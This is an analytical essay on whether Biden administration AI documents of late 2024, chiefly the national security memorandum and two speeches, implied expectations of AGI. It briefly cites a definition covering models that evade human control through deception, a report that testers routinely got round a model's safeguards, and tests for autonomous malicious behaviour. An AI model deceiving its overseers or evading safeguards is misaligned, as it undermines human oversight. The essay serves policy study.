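# AGI expectations in Biden administration national security statements during 2024

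## The documents, the speakers and how to identify a timeline claim

The Biden administration set out its view of advanced artificial intelligence in three public texts in October and November 2024, near the end of its term. President Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained it the same day in a speech at National Defense University in Washington. On November 20, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke in San Francisco at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models.

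By then, people in the AI industry were openly arguing about when someone would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. By one common definition, AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single such system could draft a contract and also plan a military supply route about as well as the people who do those jobs. None of the three texts uses the term, but all three describe large changes, some of them expected soon. Whether the administration expected AGI soon therefore depends largely on how their wording is interpreted.

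It helps to have a second, looser term. A transformative capability is an AI ability large enough to change an economy, a military balance or most work, whether or not the system that has it counts as AGI. The two come apart easily. Imagine a program that could break into almost any computer network and do nothing else. It might upset a military balance, and it would be useless for drafting a contract. An official who says that AI will change warfare has made a claim about transformative capability, and a reader needs something more, some statement about the breadth of what the system can do, before counting it as a claim about AGI. (The memorandum has a category of its own, the "frontier AI model", meaning a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance at the time.)

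### The memorandum

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI of October 30, 2023. In section 4.8, Biden gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run an interagency process and submit a proposed memorandum to him (Federal Register, 2023). That period ended on July 26, 2024, and he signed the final text about three months later. The deadline applied only to the proposal, so the gap does not prove that the drafters were late.

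In section 4.8, Biden asked for guidance for the military and the intelligence agencies on adopting AI, with rules for managing the risks, and for continued action against hostile uses of AI by adversaries. He did not ask for a forecast. The drafters wrote about the future of the technology to give reasons for the actions they were proposing, even where a sentence sounds like a prediction.

President Biden addressed his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered NSM-25, to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Such a document has legal force inside the government. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that a presidential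 directive has the same substantive effect as an executive order, whatever its title. Unless the directive provides otherwise, the office concluded, it stays in force under the next president until that president acts.

So agencies had to follow Biden's instructions, as far as existing law and available money allowed. The Energy Department had 180 days to launch a pilot project on training and running large AI models across scattered computers and data sources. The Commerce Department, through its AI Safety Institute, had to serve as the main contact for private companies that voluntarily let the government test their models. Several departments had to report their progress to the president within 270 days, and then every year for at least five years. Nobody outside the government gained a right to sue over the instructions.

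This force applies only to the instructions, such as an order to launch a pilot project, and not to predictions. Most of what Biden said about where AI was going is in the opening section on policy, which gives the reasons for the tasks that follow. Those sentences matter because he signed them after the agencies had worked through the draft, which makes them the nearest thing to an agreed government view among the three texts. But drafting across many agencies tends to favour wording that none of them objects to, so a mild sentence may have been agreed on by some people who expected far more and others who expected far less.

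Biden also attached a classified annex to the public text, covering "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), many national security directives are classified and may stay so for years or decades after the administration that issued them leaves office. The annex would be an obvious place for a more precise estimate of when particular capabilities would arrive, but it may not contain one. The public record therefore shows what the administration was willing to say openly, not necessarily everything it believed.

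The memorandum is no longer in force. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, along with dozens of other Biden actions, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He did not revoke NSM-25 with it. He told his national security adviser to review every National Security Memorandum of the Biden years and to recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The memorandum therefore outlived the order that had called for it, by more than sixteen months. Trump ended it on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), section 3(f) of which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 and its associated guidance. (The change from "NSM" to "NSPM" means little. Presidents rename their security directives when they take office, as the Congressional Research Service explains.)

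How much the replacement changed policy is debatable. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, wrote in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that he saw more continuity than change in the policy for security agencies. Either way, the rescinded directive is still evidence of what Biden's officials expected in 2024, even though its instructions no longer apply.

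### The two speeches

Sullivan announced the memorandum at the National War College, National Defense University's school for senior officers and officials. He addressed his listeners as war fighters, diplomats and intelligence officers, and told them that they would be the ones to implement it, "with no time to lose". He was explaining the directive and motivating people to carry it out, and nothing he said was binding. That role gave him a strong reason to stress how fast things were moving.

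Still, few people were better placed than Sullivan to say what the memorandum meant, because Executive Order 14110 had made the holder of his post one of the two overseers of the drafting. Where his speech goes further than the memorandum, or is less guarded, the difference could reflect what the drafters really thought, or just that people speak more loosely than they write, so each passage has to be judged separately.

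*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening* is the text of Raimondo's San Francisco speech to foreign counterparts from the ten-member network of institutes and people from the companies that build the models. The American institute belonged to her department, and she told the room that it "is not a regulator". She could urge developers to be careful but had no power through the institute to make them. She was also due to leave office, since Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before. Her speech was therefore more an appeal than the announcement of a programme, and it would be odd to read its sentences as closely as those of a directive that lawyers and agencies had reviewed.

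The White House transcript of Sullivan's speech includes the audience's laughter, so it follows what he said on the day. The Commerce Department published Raimondo's remarks "as prepared for delivery", so what she said may have differed from the text.

### What the companies were forecasting

In autumn 2024, some heads of AI companies were putting dates on their expectations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an October essay that "powerful AI", his term for something close to AGI, could come as early as 2026 (e-Discovery Team, *Dario Amodei's Vision*). In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Altman added that it might take longer,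 and TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise more than $6 billion at the time.

These public forecasts illustrate what a bold claim sounded like in late 2024. They can also lead to misreading, because someone who knows what Amodei predicted may take an official's vague "soon" to mean 2026 when the official gave no date.

### Five questions for every passage

A timeline claim states that a given AI capability will or may arrive by a given time. Official documents seldom contain one this explicit, and readers can easily create one by accident when they combine a date from one sentence with a capability from another. Asking five questions of each passage separately helps prevent this.

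1. What does the speaker say is coming? It might be AGI, some narrower ability, or only "change". More use of existing systems also counts as change, and it requires no new capability.
2. When? A year is a date. "In the near future" is much weaker, and "as early as" sets only the earliest date, which can move. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei was writing that powerful AI might arrive as soon as the next one to two years. That was a later earliest date than the one he had given in 2024, though neither statement committed him to an arrival by then.
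3. How large are the effects? A speaker can describe enormous effects without saying how capable the system behind them would be.
4. How firmly does the speaker assert it? "Will" is stronger than "may" or "could", and an "if" earlier in the sentence can weaken even a "will". Wording that weakens a claim in this way is a hedge.
5. Whose view is it? Officials often report what experts or companies think. A forecast that a speaker passes on without adopting it is an attributed forecast, and it is evidence of what the speaker had heard and thought worth repeating.

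Two statements about the same subject can make very different claims. Suppose an official says, "By 2028, AI systems will do the work of most intelligence analysts." Now suppose the official instead says, "Some researchers believe that AI systems may in time take over parts of an intelligence analyst's work."

| Question | Strong version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| What is coming? | Systems that do an analyst's whole job | Systems that do parts of the job |
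| When? | By 2028 | "In time", which is no date |
| How large are the effects? | Most of a profession | Not stated |
| How firmly? | "Will" | "May" |
| Whose view? | The official's own | Some researchers' |

Unlike the hedged version, the strong version could be refuted, since readers could check in 2029 whether it had come true. Even the strong version does not predict AGI, because it covers only intelligence analysis, and AGI would have to handle nearly every profession.

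Most real sentences fall between these two. They are firm on one question and don't address another. Near the top of Trump's replacement memorandum, for example, the White House says AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in the country's history. The wording is firm, the predicted effects are very large and the view is the president's own, but the sentence includes no date or particular capability. It is a claim about AI's importance, and someone who expected AGI within two years could agree with it as easily as someone who thought AGI would never arrive.

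The fourth question needs care when applied to a directive, where "will" and "may" can set policy or give permission. Biden set policy when he wrote that three objectives "will guide" the government's activities, and gave permission when he wrote that certain officials "may also join" a coordinating group. "Shall" is an order throughout. Counting every "will" and "may" in the memorandum would therefore show very little about how confident anyone was in the future of AI. Only sentences whose subject is the technology or its effects are candidates for timeline claims.

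Readers can also mistake statements about preparation for timeline claims. Governments plan for events they think unlikely, as a fire service does when it drills for a refinery explosion. An official who says the country must be ready for very powerful AI takes the possibility seriously enough to spend effort on it, but hasn't said how likely he thinks it is or by what year.

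## What "frontier AI" meant and how it differed from AGI

The administration called advanced AI "frontier AI", a term readers can easily mistake for a cautious name for AGI. In section 7 of the memorandum, Biden defined a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". Performance is measured by widely accepted public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, or by similar assessments of "reasoning, science, and overall capabilities".

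A frontier model has to be general-purpose, which rules out a program that only plays chess, however well it plays. It also has to be close to the best AI systems available, but it doesn't have to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as AGI does on the common definition.

The standard is relative, so some models always count as frontier models. If AI progress had stopped for good on the day Biden signed the memorandum, the best models of October 2024 would still be frontier models now. If a company had built AGI the next morning, that system would also have been a frontier model, because it would have been general-purpose and ahead of everything else. An official who calls frontier AI vital to national security has therefore not said whether AGI is coming.

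The definition is also loose, because Biden didn't say how close to the cutting edge a system had to be, or how many kinds of task it had to handle to count as general-purpose. The government was still choosing how to measure ability, and he gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to develop or recommend methods for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

Officials clearly thought that frontier AI already existed. Biden gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, a deadline that would make little sense for a hypothetical technology. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the announcement, an unnamed senior official used "frontier AI" for the capabilities that came from "the transformer and large language model revolution". The transformer is the underlying design of large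 language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of frontier AI.

Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise took the term to mean increasingly large and capable transformer models, which need far more computing power than earlier kinds. Biden's definition is a little wider because it does not specify a design, so another kind of system that overtook the transformer would count as frontier AI.

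### The "paradigm shift" and increasing generality

In section 1(d) Biden wrote of "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that recent innovations "have spurred". The shift had therefore happened before he signed, although the phrase sounds more like a prediction of AGI. He described an era of AI that rests on unprecedented concentrations of computing power and on expertise found largely in private companies. The trend was clearest in large language models, he wrote, but extended to "a broader class of increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems". Only the last sentence of the passage is about the future, and it concerns what an existing kind of technology might do. In it he told the government to consider urgently how the current paradigm "could transform the national security mission".

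As CSIS explained, the deep learning systems that national security specialists had followed since 2012 tended to be built for particular applications, such as recognising faces or voices. Frontier models can do many different jobs, and the memorandum is mostly about these newer systems.

"Increasingly general-purpose" describes a trend without specifying an end point. A system that handled five kinds of office task last year and handles fifty this year has become more general-purpose, but it may still be far from handling nearly all of them. Biden wrote that AI might continue to become more general, and he concluded in section 1(g) that systems relying, at least in part, on a shared capability might better serve functions that "individual bespoke tools" had served. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, similarly argued that agencies should share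 computing resources because the new systems were "more generally capable" than the old narrow tools but cost much more to train and run. An agency could act on both arguments while believing that AGI was impossible.

Outside specialists also discussed these passages without bringing up AGI. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum from the Center for a New American Security, Michael Depp and Vivek Chilukuri focused on who controlled the technology. The government had funded or guided radar, GPS and nuclear technology, but private companies were making most of the decisions about AI. Paul Scharre, commenting on the next paragraph, thought it acknowledged the trend towards larger, more general models. He expected "enormous geopolitical implications" but did not tie them to a particular level of intelligence.

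### The "dual-use foundation model"

A year earlier, Biden had used a different category for powerful AI. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains his definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which had to meet all of these criteria:

- Its developers trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning from patterns in the data itself without needing people to label every example.
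- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. That was a sensible precaution, because the American and British safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and found that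 people could routinely get round its safeguards, TIME reported.

These criteria are mostly absolute, so a model that met them in 2023 would still meet them in 2030, long after it had fallen behind the frontier. A new frontier model that was not good at any dangerous task would fail them. The imaginary program that only breaks into networks would also fail, because it isn't applicable across a wide range of contexts.

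The example about evading human control resembles some common fears about AGI, but a model could deceive the people overseeing it and still be unable to do an accountant's job. A model with a wide range of uses and one dangerous ability met the order's definition, even if it fell well short of human-level ability at nearly everything.

Biden kept both terms in the memorandum, telling the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models and issue guidance on dual-use foundation models. Usage elsewhere in the government was looser. In one report, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms. It noted, however, that AI specialists use the shorter term more broadly and that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities. The word "frontier" stayed in use after the administration ended. According to the Congressional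 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models".

### An official body that did name AGI

By comparison, an official report from the same weeks made AGI an explicit goal. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated November 19, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is outside the administration; Congress created it in 2000 to report to it on the security implications of trade with China.

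The commissioners defined AGI as AI that at least equals human ability in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is stricter than the first, and much stricter than the common definition of AGI. A system as good as an ordinary professional in every field would arguably meet the first condition but would certainly fail the second.

To that end, the commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which marks them as a national priority in the system that ranks defence orders. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

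The commissioners evidently thought AGI was attainable enough to be worth racing for, but their recommendation mentions AGI without giving a date for it.

The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI was also contested. Chilukuri had written in his October comments for CNAS that frontier AI "isn't the Manhattan Project", because several private companies were doing the work and selling mostly to private customers. After the report came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said, according to CSET, that such a project could be unnecessary because cheaper steps might be enough, such as reforming high-skilled immigration and widening access to computing resources. Biden had already instructed agencies on both in the memorandum.

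### Two test cases

A leading chatbot of late 2024 was a frontier model by Biden's definition, since it could write code, summarise a report and draft a letter about as well as any AI system then available. But it wasn't AGI. Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS commentators, wrote that frontier models of the time struggled, compared with people, to stay "on track", meaning to keep doing useful work towards a goal over a long period. Most jobs require that kind of sustained work. Whether the chatbot was also a dual-use foundation model depended on its size and how well it did at dangerous tasks.

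A system that could do all remote office work, meaning every job a person could do from home on a computer, would also be a frontier model on the day of its release. By the common definition it would be AGI or very close to it, and the argument would be about the thinking that remote work leaves out, such as directing a crew on a building site. By the commission's definition it would probably not qualify, since doing every office job competently is far short of surpassing the best human mind at every task. If it had enough parameters, it would very likely be a dual-use foundation model, because remote office work includes security testing, which involves looking for ways to break into clients' networks.

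| Term | Leading chatbot, late 2024 | System that does all remote office work |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI model | Yes | Yes, while it is near the best |
| Dual-use foundation model | Depends on size and dangerous abilities | Very likely, if large enough |
| AGI, common definition | No | Yes, or nearly |
| AGI, commission's definition | No | Probably not |

Both systems in the table count as frontier AI, although only the second would upend the labour market. An official who said "frontier AI" could have meant either.

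### What the missing term can show

The term AGI doesn't appear in the unclassified memorandum, Sullivan's published speech or Raimondo's prepared remarks. It also didn't come up in the background press call, where reporters asked about autonomous weapons, voluntary company commitments, unreliable AI tools and export controls.

This record has gaps. The White House transcript of Sullivan's remarks ends with him saying that he looked forward to the conversation with his audience, so anything he said in reply to questions is missing. Raimondo seems to have departed from her prepared text, judging by the quotations in TIME, so she may have used words that don't appear in it.

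The memorandum also has a classified annex. An official on the White House call said that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". This gives no particular reason to expect an AGI forecast in it, though "primarily" means it could also cover other subjects.

The administration did not publicly commit itself in these texts to a forecast of AGI under that name, but that doesn't mean officials thought AGI was far away. They had a practical reason to avoid the term, because an agency can find two frontier models and test them within 180 days, whereas its staff could take longer than that to agree on what AGI means. Officials could also describe something like AGI without naming it, and Raimondo came close when she wrote that AI had "the potential to replace the human mind".

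### Buchanan's conversation with Allen

The clearest evidence that the omission was deliberate comes from a public conversation on December 9, 2024, six weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, spoke with Gregory Allen, director of the AI centre at CSIS. The transcript is in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

Allen compared the memorandum with NSC-68, the 1950 strategy paper from the early nuclear age. He recalled that when he and Buchanan wrote about AI in 2016, the subject was mostly supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". He said frontier AI was all of that "times a million", with large general-purpose models, "and wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI".

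Allen's remark about AGI was wrong, or at least generous, as a description of the public text. Buchanan neither corrected nor discussed it. He first noted that private companies, rather than the Defense Department, were paying for this technology. Then he turned to the paradigm shift passage and, "without getting into the AGI discussion", described the shift as one from supervised learning to general-purpose systems that could do more than one discrete task or do better at a range of tasks.

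Buchanan added that colleagues at the Defense Department might say they had funded AI since the 1960s and used supervised learning all the time. He said this was good but not enough, because the government also needed to bring in large general-purpose systems that, "even if they're not general intelligence", had "tremendous value to national security".

Buchanan knew the term but chose to set it aside, at least at that event. The drafters may have done the same, though he didn't say so. His "even if" left open whether such systems were, or would soon become, general intelligence, though he gave a forecast of his own in 2025, after leaving office. He said the case for adopting frontier AI held up without AGI. If so, the drafters didn't need to agree on when AGI would arrive, or whether it would, before telling agencies to start using existing systems.

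## What the memorandum said about timing and continued progress

The firmest statement about timing from the day of the announcement is in the fact sheet the White House published with the memorandum. According to the fact sheet, the memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that frontier AI advances "will have significant implications" for national security and diplomacy "in the near future". The administration stated this as its own view, without conditions.

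The phrase "near future" applies only to AI's implications for national security. The memorandum named no capability that AI would have by then, and the phrase could mean next year or the end of the decade. The implications might not have required better models. If companies had released nothing new after October 2024, intelligence agencies would still have spent the next few years learning to translate intercepts and search archives with existing models. Rival agencies would have done the same, and the effect on security could well have been significant. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 could also have accepted the statement, and only someone who thought frontier AI would stay unimportant to security for many years had to reject it.

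A day later, AI News' *President Biden issues first National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) described the premise as a substantial impact "in the immediate future", which is larger and sooner than the White House had written.

### Is the sentence in the memorandum?

The public text of the memorandum has no equivalent statement. In section 1(c) Biden wrote that AI "has demonstrated significant and growing relevance to national security", which concerns the past and present. In section 1(g) he called AI "likely to affect almost all domains with national security significance". This prediction is broad, but it is hedged and has no date. In section 1(h) he wrote that the AI frontier "is moving quickly", which describes the pace of progress but not what it will lead to.

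The memorandum's references to time give little indication of when Biden expected AGI. He used "soon" in section 3.1(a) when discussing how much money competitors might spend on research, and "near-future" only to describe AI systems that the government should test.

There are at least two plausible explanations for the gap. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, and people who summarize such a document for reporters tend to drop the qualifications. Or the White House staff may have plainly stated a belief that the agencies had softened while negotiating the text. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the sentence is good evidence of how the White House wanted people to understand the memorandum, but weaker evidence of what all the agencies had agreed to.

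### The argument in section 1(e)

Biden's fullest reasoning about the future of the technology is in section 1(e). Without its qualifications, the argument has three steps:

1. Four "foundational drivers" have produced recent progress in AI.
2. These drivers "show little sign of abating".
3. AI under the current paradigm therefore "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

One driver is "compounding algorithmic improvements". These are better methods of training or running a model that achieve the same performance with less computation. They compound because each improvement multiplies the effect of earlier ones. If researchers halve the computation needed every year for three years, the same performance requires an eighth of the original computation.

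More efficient hardware means chips that do more calculations for each dollar or unit of electricity, so a company can train a larger model on the same budget.

Biden also listed industry's growing willingness to invest in research and development. In the December 2024 conversation published by CSIS, Gregory Allen told Ben Buchanan that some of the largest AI providers, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy infrastructure in 2025. But willingness to invest is the easiest of the four factors to lose, because investors can change their minds within months, while researchers will still know how to use a better training method.

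The remaining driver is growth in training data (the text, images, code and other material that a model learns from). It has the most obvious limit, because people have written a finite amount of text, although developers can look for other kinds of data.

The effects of the drivers multiply. If a company triples its spending, buys chips that are one and a half times as efficient, and uses methods that need half the computation, its next training run is effectively nine times as large (3 × 1.5 × 2). If its spending stops growing, the run is still three times as large. Progress can therefore continue if one driver stops, which makes Biden's second step fairly robust.

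All of this concerns what goes into a model, so the conclusion about what the model can do assumes that larger inputs will keep producing more capable systems, as they had in the past. AI developers had some evidence for this in the scaling laws. Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, explained in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI* that according to these laws, models perform better as developers increase their size, computing power and training data. But the laws summarise past results, and a model's average score can rise steadily while it still can't do an important job. Biden didn't say how much more powerful a model becomes when its inputs grow ninefold, or whether any amount of growth would lead to AGI.

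A shortage of electricity, which isn't among the four drivers in section 1(e), could also slow progress. Buchanan told Allen that the current kind of AI needed large amounts of capital, chips, data and electricity, and that he wasn't "really worried about the first three" in the United States. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permitting for power plants and transmission lines.

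### How much the hedges concede

Section 1(e) opens with the statement that "predicting technological change with certainty is impossible". Officials could have written this whether they were nearly sure of rapid progress or doubted it, because it rules out only certainty.

The more important hedge is "may" in the conclusion, which is weaker than the premises. If the drivers caused the recent progress and show little sign of weakening, the natural conclusion is that progress will probably continue. Biden could have written "will probably" and still admitted that certainty was impossible. Perhaps the drafters saw the gap between inputs and capabilities, or perhaps "may" was the word every agency could accept.

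Because the memorandum said only that AI progress may continue, its conclusion is almost impossible to refute. It would have been consistent with a slightly better chatbot in 2025, with AGI, or even with a complete halt in November 2024. AI did keep improving after 2024, but this doesn't show that the drafters foresaw how far or how fast it would advance.

A weak conclusion was enough for the memorandum's purpose, however. In the rest of section 1(e), Biden wrote that developing and using these systems takes resources, infrastructure and skills that often differ from those that earlier technologies needed. An official planning a computing centre that will run for ten years needs to know that much larger models are a realistic possibility, but doesn't need to know the year in which one will match a human professional.

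### How outside analysts read the passage

In the CNAS commentary, Caleb Withers called section 1(e) "critical" and went well beyond it. He thought the trends could "likely continue", so that by 2030 developers would train frontier models with at least 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is almost a fourfold increase every year for about seven years. Biden gave no number or year in section 1(e), and wrote "may" rather than "likely".

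Withers also praised the memorandum for recognising that it would be "reckless to fail to prepare" for dramatic advances, including in areas where models had so far been disappointing. This is closer to what Biden wrote. It is a judgement about risk that can be right even if the advances probably won't happen.

Corrigan disagreed. Writing between the election and Trump's inauguration, he argued that national security leaders had accepted the industry's belief in ever larger models just as that approach "may be running out of track". He pointed to soaring energy demands and to researchers who doubted the gains were worth the cost. He wrote that many experts thought existing techniques were already reaching their limits. He worried that government support would commit the country to an expensive method while China found a cheaper one.

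Corrigan made the memorandum sound more confident than it was. He quoted Biden's officials as writing that the government must embrace frontier models as they "become more powerful and general purpose", but the official version on govinfo reads "may continue to become".

The correction doesn't affect his main complaint, because a government can bet heavily on a trend while admitting that the trend may end. He was objecting to what Biden told agencies to do. Where appropriate, they were to design and build facilities capable of running frontier AI, and to encourage private investment in strategic AI technologies.

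Biden allowed for a change of method in section 7, where he defined "critical technical artifacts" as information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities. Under the dominant approach of 2024, these included the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which a thief could copy. Biden added that "future paradigms may rely on different" artifacts. This wording is mainly there so that the duty to protect such secrets wouldn't lapse if the technology changed. It also shows that the drafters didn't assume the current approach was permanent. But it doesn't indicate when AGI might arrive, because a new approach could bring it sooner, or could be what the field needs after the old one has stalled.

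Other analysts said little about when new capabilities would arrive. In their explanation of the memorandum, Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS quoted the passage in section 1(d) about the paradigm shift, which had already happened, to explain why the administration considered frontier AI such a pressing priority. They left out the forecast in section 1(e).

Two commentators in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* seemed to see the near term as a matter of adopting existing systems. Owen Daniels expected the memorandum to push security agencies to seek innovative applications. Sam Bresnick saw clear potential uses for frontier models in military decision-making and logistics, but wrote that these had "largely yet to be proven". If he was right, significant implications in the near future depended at least partly on whether agencies could make the models useful.

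### "Current and near-future AI systems"

In section 3.3, on managing risks, Biden wrote that "current and near-future AI systems could pose significant safety, security, and trustworthiness risks", and he described the systems the same way in two sets of testing orders. Mentioning near-future systems was safe, because companies were releasing new models every few months and some of the next ones were probably already in development. The phrase "current and near-future" implies that the risks were close, since it includes systems that people were already using. But Biden didn't specify how capable the next systems would be, and he wrote only that the systems "could" pose risks.

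The orders are more specific about capabilities. In its tests before release, the AI Safety Institute had to assess how well each frontier model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

Autonomous malicious behaviour means taking a series of harmful steps without a person directing each one. A system might break into a network, find the valuable files, copy them and erase its traces. A model that could do this would be dangerous, but it could still be far from AGI if it could do little else.

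The item about developing other models comes closest to the debate over AGI. Many forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, because each generation could help build a better one. Biden's wording is narrower and covers the development of models "with such capabilities", meaning the dangerous capabilities on the list. A system that could adapt an existing model for hacking would be a concern under this item, even if it couldn't improve on the world's best models.

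### Whether a test implies an expectation

Testing a model for a dangerous capability can be worthwhile even if the model is unlikely to have it. Suppose the test costs $1 million, missing the capability would cost $10 billion, and a warning would prevent the loss. The test is then worth its price if the chance of finding the capability is above one in 10,000.

The orders show that the drafters thought models that companies would release within months could have these capabilities. Someone certain that AI could never act autonomously would have considered the test a waste of money. But the drafters' belief could have been anywhere from a small suspicion to near certainty.

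The institute had begun such tests before Biden ordered them. It and its British counterpart tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release on October 22, 2024, two days before he signed the memorandum. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports the results. To measure how well the model could develop AI, the American testers gave it software tools and asked it to make other machine-learning models faster or more accurate. It averaged 57 percent on a scale where 0 percent meant no improvement and 100 percent meant the most that people had achieved. The best earlier model in the comparison averaged 48 percent.

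The model did less well on other tests. It solved 32.5 percent of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, slightly below the best comparison model. It scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialised software.

The institute could therefore already measure models' partial ability to build AI when Biden ordered tests for it. This makes the order look more like a decision to keep monitoring an existing ability that might grow than like a prediction. A second joint test followed within two months of the signing. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* found that o1 performed largely on par with earlier models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography challenges.

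In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their work a "partial assessment" at one point in time and wrote that judging the probability of a risk would require considering other factors. They also noted that they had spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so the results might understate what the models could do.

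The orders indicate that the drafters expected new models to appear often. Biden gave the National Security Agency 120 days to build the capacity for "rapid systematic classified testing" of cyber threats. He also told the Energy Department to complete its first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of the department's nuclear security agency receiving it. A year-long review would have been little use if companies replaced their models every few months. Withers also noticed the memorandum's longer time horizon. Biden's 2023 executive order had asked for many one-time reports, whereas the memorandum called for an "enduring capability" to test.

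### The deadlines

The memorandum's many dates are deadlines for the agencies' work. Biden signed it on October 24, 2024, so the 180-day tasks were due on April 22, 2025, and the 270-day tasks on July 21. His term ended on January 20, 88 days after he signed. Allen and Goldston pointed out that a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines, whoever won the election. Vivek Chilukuri wrote in the CNAS commentary that meeting any deadline after January 20 would depend on the next administration.

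Cody Cornell, an executive at the security software company Swimlane, said in ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum on AI* that the memorandum's "ambitious timelines" showed the urgency of American strategy. He was referring to the agencies' schedule, but readers could misunderstand the word because in debates about AGI it usually refers to when AGI will arrive. Cornell also asked where the money would come from.

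Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks in the memorandum that were due within a year and for which the AI Safety Institute was wholly or partly responsible. He thought the institute lacked significant funding and staff. That workload shows that the White House was in a hurry, but the reason could have been that AI was about to change, that the government was already behind, or that the president's term was ending.

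Some of the memorandum's deadlines were fairly relaxed. Agencies had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for future classified tests of chemical and biological threats, and 540 days, until April 2026, to write guidance on computer-based research in those fields. An official who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2026 might have wanted the guidance sooner, but deadlines also depend on how fast an office can work, so they are only weak evidence that the drafters expected slower progress.

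The yearly progress reports, which Biden required for "at least the next 5 years", are also weak evidence of what the drafters expected. They don't show that the drafters thought the government would be handling AI in much the same way at the end of the decade, because "at least" leaves the end open and yearly reporting is a normal way to follow anything that keeps changing. Trump's replacement memorandum of June 2026 also required annual reviews, one of them expressly because of AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities". That memorandum ended Biden's reporting cycle about six weeks before the second round was due.

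### Which passages imply nearness

Different passages in the memorandum imply that the effects of AI, the next models or the need for the government to act are near. None of them gives a date for reaching a particular level of capability, and all of them are consistent with AGI being thirty years away.

| Passage | How it bears on timing | What is near, or what is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet: significant implications "in the near future" | Implies nearness | Effects on security, at no stated level of capability |
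| Section 1(d): the government "must urgently consider" the current paradigm | Implies nearness | The need to act |
| Section 1(h): the frontier "is moving quickly" | Implies nearness | The pace in 2024, with no end point |
| Section 3.3: "current and near-future AI systems" | Implies nearness, with a hedge | The next models, which "could" pose risks |
| Section 3.3: rapid tests and 30-day evaluations | Implies nearness | The arrival of new models to test |
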